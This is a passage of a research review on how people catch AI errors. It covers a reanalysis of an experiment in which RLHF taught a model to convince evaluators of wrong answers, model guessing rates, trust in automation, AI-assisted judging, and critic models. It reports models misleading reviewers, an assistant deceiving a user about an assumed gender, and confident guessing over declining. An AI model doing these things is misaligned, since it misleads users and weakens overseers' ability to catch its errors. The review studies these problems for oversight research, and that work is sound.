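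When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then reran the general-reward setting with several changes. Both models saw the whole passage, the newer Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model had to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

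This is strong evidence that the original result for correctness depended on the set-up, but weaker evidence about how convincing the errors were, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. The false acceptance rate might have risen in the corrected version too. Even if it had risen as much as in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%, the better accuracy would have reduced undetected errors from about 24% of answers to 20%. In the original experiment, they rose from roughly 22% to 35%.

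In another test, Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole cause, although they attribute the pattern entirely to it in their summary. The choice of model or the wording of the instructions must also have mattered. They see this as a further sign that the result is fragile. They didn't rerun the other two settings with corrections, partly because they had little computing power.

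#### The original authors' response

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. Real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long article, so the researchers withheld the passage to imitate this weak supervision. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies without the computing power of the largest AI developers may face the same problem. They still call the effect unintended because they hadn't instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, but they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

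Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices and presents its method as standard RLHF. The comparison with busy raters also overstates the similarity. Someone with three minutes can still search a passage for a name or a quotation, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators could, while a reward model without the passage can only judge whether an argument sounds good.

#### What remains of the claim

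The model learned to persuade a judge that couldn't check its claims, and its arguments then also worked better on people who had the passage. Persuasiveness learned under poor supervision can therefore carry over to somewhat better supervision. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large it usually is.

The programming result is probably the most robust, because the reward there depended partly on whether the program worked. Chandna and colleagues themselves doubt that the flaws explain most of this result. But only ten people evaluated the programs, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

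Chandna and colleagues agree with the theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that developers optimised using user feedback. The remaining disagreement is about how strong the incentive is when developers give paid raters and reward models enough information to judge correctness.

### How often current models guess

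The trend away from avoidance hasn't continued in every model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" on the AA-Omniscience test. The rate is the share of factual questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, so it has the same form as i/(a + i).

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol. The previous month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

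Capability doesn't explain these differences. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored within a point of each other on the company's general index, yet one guessed more than four times as often. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the factual questions but still guessed on most of those it couldn't answer. A more capable model from the same developer isn't necessarily more cautious either. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the general index but guessed more.

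A high guessing rate doesn't always mean many wrong answers, because a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess. If Argon failed to answer half of the questions correctly, about 2% of its responses would be wrong. Carbon, with a guessing rate of 11%, would have to fail on no more than about 18% of the questions to keep wrong answers that low.

The rates also can't be used to extend Zhou and colleagues' trend line, because the questions are different. Artificial Analysis (2026) had recently revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones. No human reviewers took part, so the rates don't show how many guesses people would catch. But many of the guesses are probably plausible errors, since a wrong date or surname usually looks like a right one.

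#### When a model should decline

Developers can influence how often a model guesses. In a 2025 follow-up, *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, Zhou's co-author Moros-Daval proposes estimating the model's confidence in each answer and substituting "I don't know" when it falls below a threshold such as 80%.

The right threshold depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and declining scores nothing. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if

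p > k/(1 + k).

It makes sense for a model to answer only when it is at least 80% confident if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. A test that counts only correct answers has no penalty for wrong ones, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who train or select models by such a test will therefore favour guessing. Artificial Analysis' general index partly offsets this because it gives credit for not guessing as well as for accuracy, though it gives accuracy twice the weight.

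However, a cautious model also withholds correct answers. If it declines ten questions on which it is 70% confident, and its confidence is accurate, it avoids three errors but withholds seven correct answers. The method also depends on accurate confidence estimates, and Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can make them less accurate. Moros-Daval therefore wants to set thresholds that account for question difficulty, so that on questions people find easy, users can expect the model either to answer correctly or to admit it doesn't know.

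### The easy errors that remain

Zhou and colleagues found that larger models still failed on questions that people consider easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this is true of current models. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers chose starting questions that were simple to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a leading model's failure look absurd.

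The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When the researchers required a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so they failed more from inconsistency than from inability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

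These percentages overstate how often models fail on easy questions in everyday use, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The variation between models is more informative. Consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so errors on easy questions are much rarer in some models than in others, though no model has eliminated them.

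In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the highest score went to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. This fits the fear that better models will rarely make errors on easy questions but will still often make plausible guesses. However, one model's results on two different tests can't establish a trend. Researchers would have to give the same questions to several generations of models and ask people to judge the wrong answers.

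People don't always notice errors in someone else's work that they would easily avoid in their own. If a model reports that five mugs have no steam when the correct number is four, a reviewer can find the mistake in seconds by looking at the picture, but not from the report alone, because nothing in it looks wrong. Similarly, a clerk who receives only the figures that a model has read from thousands of scanned forms couldn't spot a misread figure, even if a child could have read it correctly.

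## What visible errors do to trust and later checking

A reviewer who notices an AI error may check later outputs more carefully, but may also stop using a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. An earlier, visible fault might have made the ship's crew more careful, but a similar fault in the mills might have driven more operators back to manual control.

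### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, usually themselves. In three experiments, the task was to predict how MBA students had performed compared with their classmates, using eight facts from their applications. In the other two, the task was to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. Before betting, some participants saw practice forecasts and the true results. In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see the model's forecasts, the human's, both or neither.

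The model was better at both tasks, with people's average error 15% to 29% larger than the model's for students and 90% to 97% larger for airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Most of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less often than people who hadn't seen its forecasts, although in one experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

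The largest experiment, with 1,036 participants, gives an idea of how much accuracy people lose by abandoning the model. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had. The model's forecasts were off by an average of 4.3 places in the ranking, and people's own by 8.3. Each person who switched to their own forecasts therefore nearly doubled their expected error, but only about 8 in 100 switched, so the group's average error rose by about 0.3 places.

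Seeing the errors made people's estimates of accuracy more realistic. In the first experiment, participants earned a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. The average earnings imply that the model managed this about 18% of the time and participants about 14%. People who had seen no forecasts guessed 47% for the model and 37% for themselves. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed 37% and 32%, which was still too high but closer to the truth, and their estimate of the model's lead (5 points) was nearly right. Yet most of them still bet on their own forecasts. Across the experiments, people who had equal confidence in the model and the human tended to choose the human.

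*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people judge automation against a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that it will perform flawlessly. The airline experiment partly supports this. Participants who hadn't seen any forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed six.

People could recognise the forecasting errors only by seeing the true results, so the errors weren't obvious. Participants also had to accept or reject all of a forecaster's predictions together, whereas a reviewer can usually correct one output and keep the next. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Reviewers may therefore be less likely to abandon an AI if they can edit its work.

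### When an easy failure is a warning

Seeing a system fail at easy tasks can also put people off using it for harder ones. In two laboratory experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid. For some, the aid failed only on difficult trials, while for others it failed on easy ones. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and they performed worse overall.

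Their reaction makes sense if machines fail the way people do. Someone who can't add two small numbers probably can't do calculus. But a failure on an easy task is evidence of a bad system only to the extent that bad systems fail at easy tasks more often than good ones do.

A reviewer who reacts to an AI model's failure on an easy test as if a person had failed it can reject the model too quickly. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a new assistant is good at difficult work. If the assistant is human, a good one might fail an easy test 1% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so a single failure cuts the chance that the assistant is good to 17%. If the assistant is an AI model, a good one might fail 2% of the time and a bad one 4%, so the same failure leaves a 67% chance that it is good.

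An error on an easy task is stronger evidence about a difficult task when both depend on the same ability. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, the reviewer has good reason to distrust its reading of charts, but much less reason to distrust its knowledge of contract law. An error on an easy task is also a useful warning if its cause affects everything the system does. For example, if an assistant summarises the wrong patient's file, every conclusion it draws from that file is suspect.

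*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of task difficulty on how much people rely on an aid. Difficulty can make people feel that they need the aid, so they follow it even when they would do better alone. But the aid also makes more mistakes on difficult tasks, and people who notice them may rely on it less. Seeing the aid fail at an easy task could therefore help someone who was relying too much on a poor aid.

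### Severe errors and late errors

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether the severity and timing of an error affect users' trust. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each watched a classifier judge 14 images. For most participants, it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either the first, the last or a random one. The rest saw no mistakes. The researchers had chosen the severe and minor mistakes using ratings from a separate group.

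Participants then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the minor ones. One participant wrote that the system had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last.

In the military setting, a severe final mistake left trust about 0.85 points lower than no mistake did. In the social media setting, the gap was 0.55 points, which was too small to rule out chance. This difference doesn't show that military users are less forgiving, because each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people and the setting had no significant effect overall. The evidence that the effect of severity depends on timing is also fairly weak, since the interaction was no longer significant when Freel and colleagues left out the participants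 who saw no mistakes.

A late mistake is fresh in people's minds when they give their rating, and it leaves no time for correct answers to restore trust. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, though some participants who saw a mistake on the first social media image said that the later correct judgements had changed their minds.

It also measured what people said about their trust, not what they did next. Someone who gives a low rating might check every later image carefully or stop using the classifier.

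### The cost of giving AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows the harm under-reliance on AI can do. In it, 227 radiologists estimated how likely it was that patients had various conditions visible on a chest X-ray. Sometimes they also saw an AI system's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

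The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their own estimates towards the AI's. Its help improved their answers when it was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved the answers of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident.

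Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as an independent second opinion even though its output was based on the same X-ray.

For example, suppose that a patient is as likely to have a disease as not, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The radiologist and the AI both see the shadow and both say 67%. If their opinions were independent, the combined odds would be

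2 × 2 = 4 to 1,

or 80%. But both opinions come from the same shadow, so the right answer is still 67%. A radiologist who counts the AI's opinion as independent but gives it half the proper weight reaches odds of

2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 to 1,

or 74%. They have underweighted the AI and still become too confident.

In the researchers' model, AI help would still improve radiologists' answers if underweighting were their only mistake, but by less than it could. Counting the same evidence twice explains how help can make some answers worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist working without AI or to the AI alone.

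The experiment shows that even experts who keep using an accurate system can lose much of its value by discounting its advice. Nothing in the experiment suggests that visible errors caused the discounting, but if a visible error made experts discount the advice further, they would lose more.

### How a good record reduces checking

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes how people come to rely too much on automation. Each correct recommendation raises a person's trust and makes checking seem less worthwhile. As long as the system is right, checking less has no bad consequences, so the person feels justified in checking even less. Noticing a failure reverses this process. If failures are rare, the person may have almost stopped checking by the time the next one occurs.

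Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, heard similar accounts in interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One had checked a system's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and left it to do the task. Another reported checking more after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, an experience that the participant said "snapped me out of it".

Expertise doesn't prevent this decline. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Some people may trust a system even before it has a long record of success. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, asked 63 people to try an AI research assistant for about 15 minutes. The assistant required them to approve its work at several points, but 35% still reported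 high trust in its summaries without further human checking. These were stated attitudes, so some of them might have checked a summary that mattered to them.

#### An experiment on rare failures

Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether a longer run of correct advice makes people more likely to accept an error. They trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and diagnose its faults by hand. The students then worked with an automated aid that suggested a diagnosis for each fault. They could check each diagnosis by opening the relevant gauges, and the researchers had warned them that the aid wasn't perfect.

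The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one. Among students who hadn't seen it fail before, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that rarer errors are more likely to be accepted. However, the longer run lasted only two hours, which may be too short to produce the inattention of a doctor or programmer who has used a reliable system for months without a serious error.

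Half the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. In the two-hour groups, students who had seen the early failure lost trust in the aid and regained it slowly, but they kept checking thoroughly. They opened 97% of the gauges they needed, compared with 92% among students who hadn't seen an early failure.

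Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. A record of which pages or files a reviewer opened can therefore make a review look more careful than it was.

These wrong diagnoses were plausible errors, because students had to open several gauges to discover them. But students who accepted one could still find out soon afterward, because the alarm light stayed red after a wrong repair. The experiment shows that discovering one plausible error can make people better at catching the next error of the same kind.

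### Does alertness carry over to plausible errors?

An earlier experiment with the spacecraft simulation suggests that noticing an error makes people alert to similar errors rather than more careful in general. If so, an occasional obvious error may not protect them against plausible ones. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed results from 23 students. During training, some students encountered two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only told that failures were possible.

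In the main session, the aid again failed to raise an alarm for one of the faults. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. Experiencing one real failure seems to have helped the first group about as much as the training had helped the second.

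But students who had learned to watch for missed alarms didn't check diagnoses any more carefully. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant gauges when the aid suggested a diagnosis. When it finally suggested a wrong one, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had experienced missed alarms in the main session by then, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, the wrong diagnosis came on the next fault after a missed alarm, when any general alertness should have been high.

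Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which wrong diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses more but not to watch more closely for missed alarms. The groups in these studies were too small to rule out a moderate carry-over. The studies also compared two functions of an aid, so they don't directly test whether obvious errors make people alert to plausible ones.

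#### Visible failures and hidden defects in code

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment that comes closer to that test. Thirty-six people who knew Python worked with a coding agent on two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed its automatic tests, and one with a defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

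They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate was 39% when the hidden defect came before that round's visible failure and 40% when it came after. This suggests visible failures didn't help them catch hidden defects, but the comparison is imperfect. By the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure, so half of the "before" cases also came after one.

Timing also seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people alert and that a single success made them relax again. But if alertness had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The 11 cases came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The difference remained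 after adjusting for task difficulty, but it is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

The improvement between rounds was larger. After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had done, so they could learn that work they thought was finished was wrong. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks produced evidence of the defect more often (57% of cases, up from 42%), and they were better at recognising it. One participant said failing a task that had seemed to go well made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone saw their results and there was no comparison group.

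The coding and spacecraft experiments both suggest that people improve most at catching the kind of error they have learned about. A programmer who sees a crash learns to look for crashes, but may need to discover that they have missed a plausible error before they become alert to that kind. In ordinary work they often don't discover it, because nothing like the red alarm light reveals the error.

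#### How much alertness would be enough?

Even if obvious errors made reviewers more alert, reviewers would still miss some of them. Suppose a system makes 20 plausible errors per 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 31% of them, as participants did with the hardest type of error in *Bias in the Loop*. If the system also made ten obvious errors and reviewers caught 82% of those, about two more errors would get through. To offset them, the obvious errors would have to raise the catch rate for plausible ones from 31% to 40%, assuming all errors are equally harmful.

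A rise like the one from 39% to 50% in the coding experiment would be enough if it lasted. If it disappeared after the next correct output, obvious errors would have to be frequent to keep reviewers alert, and errors that frequent might lead people to abandon the system.

None of these experiments exposed working professionals to obvious errors and then measured how many plausible ones they caught over the following weeks. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 independent judgements from people who had seen obvious errors and as many from people who hadn't. They would also have to count the people who stopped using the system, because if the most sceptical reviewers left, the catch rate among the rest could fall even though the errors had made each of them more careful.

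## Can AI assistance expose plausible errors?

Better tools might raise catch rates even if reviewers are no more careful. A second AI model that pointed to the suspect sentence, for example, might make System B's rare but plausible errors as quick to find as System A's obvious ones. Reviewers would then catch 90% of B's errors instead of 20%, and B would clearly be the safer system.

AI assistance helps people catch plausible errors only if it points to the real error. It can also make people miss more errors by giving them reasons to believe a wrong answer.

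### People judging with and without help

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgements with and without AI help on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an agent's behaviour was suspicious. Others tested factual knowledge and reasoning, or asked which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

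Their 416 online raters gave 35,613 judgements, three for each question in each of three conditions. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer. In one condition, raters had no AI help. In the other two, they had one of these kinds:

- *Candidate answers:* Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose between them. The answers appeared in random order, with no sign of which one the model had ranked first. The researchers wanted to see whether alternatives would help people notice that the model's first choice was wrong.
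- *Subtasks:* Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. If its answers mostly agreed, it filled in a suggestion that the rater could edit. Otherwise, it left the subtask to the rater. It then split up whatever was still unresolved, or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

The models also answered every question by themselves. This allowed the researchers to calculate human accuracy given a wrong model answer,

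P(human answer right | model answer wrong).

This is similar to detectability, except that the raters answered the question themselves instead of checking the model's answer. A rater who rejected the model's wrong answer but chose a different wrong one counted as wrong.

On the questions that Claude got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with Claude's candidate answers. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, Gemini's subtasks lowered human accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. But overall accuracy changed little. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks.

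The overall figures hide the loss because help also made people agree with the models more often when the models were right, which was nearly two-thirds of the time. The percentages imply these numbers of right human answers per 1,000 questions:

| | Claude's candidate answers | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 347 questions | 366 questions |
| People right on these, without → with help | 127 → 71 | 132 → 80 |
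| Model right | 653 questions | 634 questions |
| People right on these, without → with help | 498 → 546 | 493 → 565 |
| People right overall, without → with help | 625 → 617 | 625 → 645 |

With subtasks, people missed 52 more of the model's errors but went wrong on 72 fewer questions that the model had answered correctly. This helps overall only if missing an error is less than about 1.4 times as harmful as overruling a correct answer. With candidate answers, people missed 56 more errors and went wrong on only 48 fewer questions that the model had answered correctly.

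In safety work, missing an error is often much worse than raising a false alarm. When raters judged detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. They did better on safe plans.

The effect of help also varied between datasets. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine treats groups of people differently. But candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of fact-finding questions, perhaps partly because the assistant couldn't search the web.

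Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused these changes. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the robot tasks, only 11 people worked without help, while 43 had subtasks. If the 11 were unusually careful, some of the difference came from who took part. The model's own answers also came from separate runs, so the helper may have shown raters something different from those answers.

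Even so, accuracy on the models' errors fell by a similar amount with both kinds of help. The results were in the same direction as those from the trial of doctors who received altered ChatGPT advice, but unlike that trial, this study included a comparison with unaided people.

### How the help misled people

In one conversation from the deception dataset, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The assistant chose "statistically less likely", assuming the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information. All three raters without help recognised the deception, but two of the three who saw candidate answers did not. The correct answer was among the candidates, and its rationale included a reference to the earlier assumption. But according to the other candidate's rationale, the assistant was truthfully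 admitting what it didn't know.

When Claude's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about preferred replies. Both tasks had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have done better. People found these questions hard even without help, but showing raters the right answer among the candidates usually wasn't enough to make them choose it.

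Subtasks were meant to give people the parts the model was unsure about. On the cultural knowledge questions, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so people were mostly reviewing the model's work.

Dividing a question into parts can also hide a mistake that every part shares. In one case, raters chose between two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. Gemini filled in B as the more empathetic reply and as the better one overall. All three raters who had this help chose B, taking 57 to 347 seconds. The three raters without help had chosen A, the reply the user preferred, in 27 to 80 seconds. Preferring B is partly a matter of taste, but the extra time evidently didn't make the raters more independent of the model.

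AI assistance can even introduce errors that the model doesn't make by itself. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about birth years. But its subtasks started three raters from three different facts, and each rater named a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found the right name.

### When the helper has the same blind spots

A helper is most useful when it makes different errors from the system under review. Shi and colleagues used a correlation to measure how much errors overlapped, where 0 means that one source's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Claude and Gemini.

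Claude answered 67.0% of the held-out test questions correctly. Always choosing the right answer when either Claude or Gemini had it would have raised accuracy to 74.9%, and doing the same with Claude and unaided people would have raised it to 79.1%. Gemini therefore had the right answer for about 24% of the questions Claude got wrong, and people had it for about 37%. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, so a reviewer who is worse at the task can still be the better check.

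In this experiment, the helper was the same model whose errors the researchers were counting. If Claude misread a conversation, the misreading would usually be the more convincing of its candidate answers. The results are therefore strong evidence against asking a model to help people check its own work, but weaker evidence against using a different helper. Sonnet and Flash are also not their developers' most capable models. A stronger helper would make fewer wrong suggestions, though people might be even more likely to accept the ones it did make.

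### Models that look for errors

A *critic model* reads an output and points out possible flaws instead of suggesting an answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries than they found unaided. A similar improvement would raise the catch rate for System B's errors from 20% to 30% and lower its undetected error rate from 1.6% to 1.4%, which is still above System A's 1.0%.

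CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to find bugs in code, also improved people's performance. But according to Shi and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Current models are much better at finding errors. In October 2026, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues reported testing 15 language models on clinical research papers with methodological errors, such as a flawed procedure for randomising participants. The models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, while human reviewers found 27%, according to the Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (Geekweek Interia).

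The human figure comes from an older experiment, which Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. In it, 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read three papers without knowing that they contained planted errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites similar findings from research in which peer reviewers found an average of three out of nine planted errors and nearly a quarter found at most one.

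Models might have seen the old papers, or discussions of them, during training, so Rust's team also tested the models on clinical trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Claude Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the newer trials. The models' average reviewing times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes, according to the Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026).

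The gap between models and people is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is less certain. The 99% and the 27% come from different papers, so it is fairer to compare 96% with 27%. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, used a fixed answer key to decide whether each review had identified an error. They didn't know which model had written each review, but they may have found a related model's wording easier to match to the key. The figures also count only errors found, so a model that objected to many sound methods could still score well.

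Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found similarly rapid progress in checking research on public policy. Early reasoning models detected about 30% of errors. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best model detected 99% in a set of single-error tests. At that pace, negative results can go out of date quickly, and this may have happened to Dycke and Gurevych's finding in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*.

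Some studies rate whole reviews instead of counting the errors they find. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviews of 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. These ratings are less relevant to catching errors, because a fluent and thorough review may impress an editor while missing a serious flaw.

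#### What a good critic could do for a reviewer

Suppose a critic examines 1,000 outputs from System B, of which 20 are wrong. The critic flags 96% of the errors and also objects to 5% of the correct outputs. The reviewer gets 68 warnings, 19 of which identify real errors. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each warning and recognises 90% of those errors, they catch about 17 in just over 11 hours. Without the critic, they would spend 83 hours checking every output for five minutes each and catch four errors. The critic reduces the undetected error rate from 1.6% to about 0.3%, well below System A's, even though most of its warnings are false.

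If the critic instead shares B's blind spots and flags only 24% of its errors, the reviewer catches about four, no better than before, though in far less time. The reviewer could also easily mistake the absence of warnings for evidence that the other outputs are sound.

The clinical study can't show which case is more realistic, because its errors didn't come from a language model doing ordinary work. A critic that finds nearly every error of a standard type in a research paper may still miss an error that a similar model makes and explains well. To find out, researchers would have to test critics on errors that models make naturally and count how many of those errors people then reject.

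### Checking that a critic found the real flaw

A critic can correctly reject an answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a dosage calculation uses the wrong body weight in its second step, but the critic flags the rounding in the last step. The critic would pass a test that measures only whether it rejected the calculation, but a doctor who followed its advice would correct the rounding and still prescribe the wrong dose.

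Recchia and colleagues created *FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban. Each contains questions with long solutions, and experts have either confirmed that a solution is correct or marked its specific errors. Researchers can use these annotations to check whether a critic found the actual flaw and whether its critique led a person to find it.

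The researchers gathered some of the flawed solutions by selecting models' wrong answers. For others, they asked models to insert flaws, which people then reviewed and experts sometimes rewrote. Models varied in how well they criticised the solutions, and on some tasks the experts beat even the best model. These results are from 2025, so the comparison may be different with current models.

The collection focuses on errors that make the final answer wrong. A critic that can solve the problem itself can therefore tell that something is wrong by comparing answers, though it still has to locate the mistake. Comparing answers wouldn't work for a report that reaches the right conclusion but misstates a risk.

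### Other ways to make errors visible

Besides using critics, developers can have a model explain its answers, show how confident it is, or abstain when it answers the same question inconsistently. An employer can ask reviewers to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer.

| Method | Measured result | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | People found about 50% more flaws in summaries | The critic misses the same errors as the model |
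| Explanations | With a rationale for each candidate, raters chose the right one 11% of the time on deception questions where Claude's first choice was wrong | The model can justify a wrong answer as convincingly as a right one |
| Deciding first | People were right on 36.7% of Claude's errors without seeing its answers, and 20.6% after seeing them | Reviewers can't judge the matter alone, or they abandon a sound first answer |
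| Showing uncertainty | Claude's stated confidence separated its right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 | The model is confident and wrong |
| Abstaining when repeated answers disagree | Agreement between a small model's repeated answers had an average AUROC of 0.70 | The model makes the same error every time |

Explanations are more useful when they give the reviewer something to check. Shi and colleagues cite research by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could verify. The solutions became easier to follow but somewhat less accurate.

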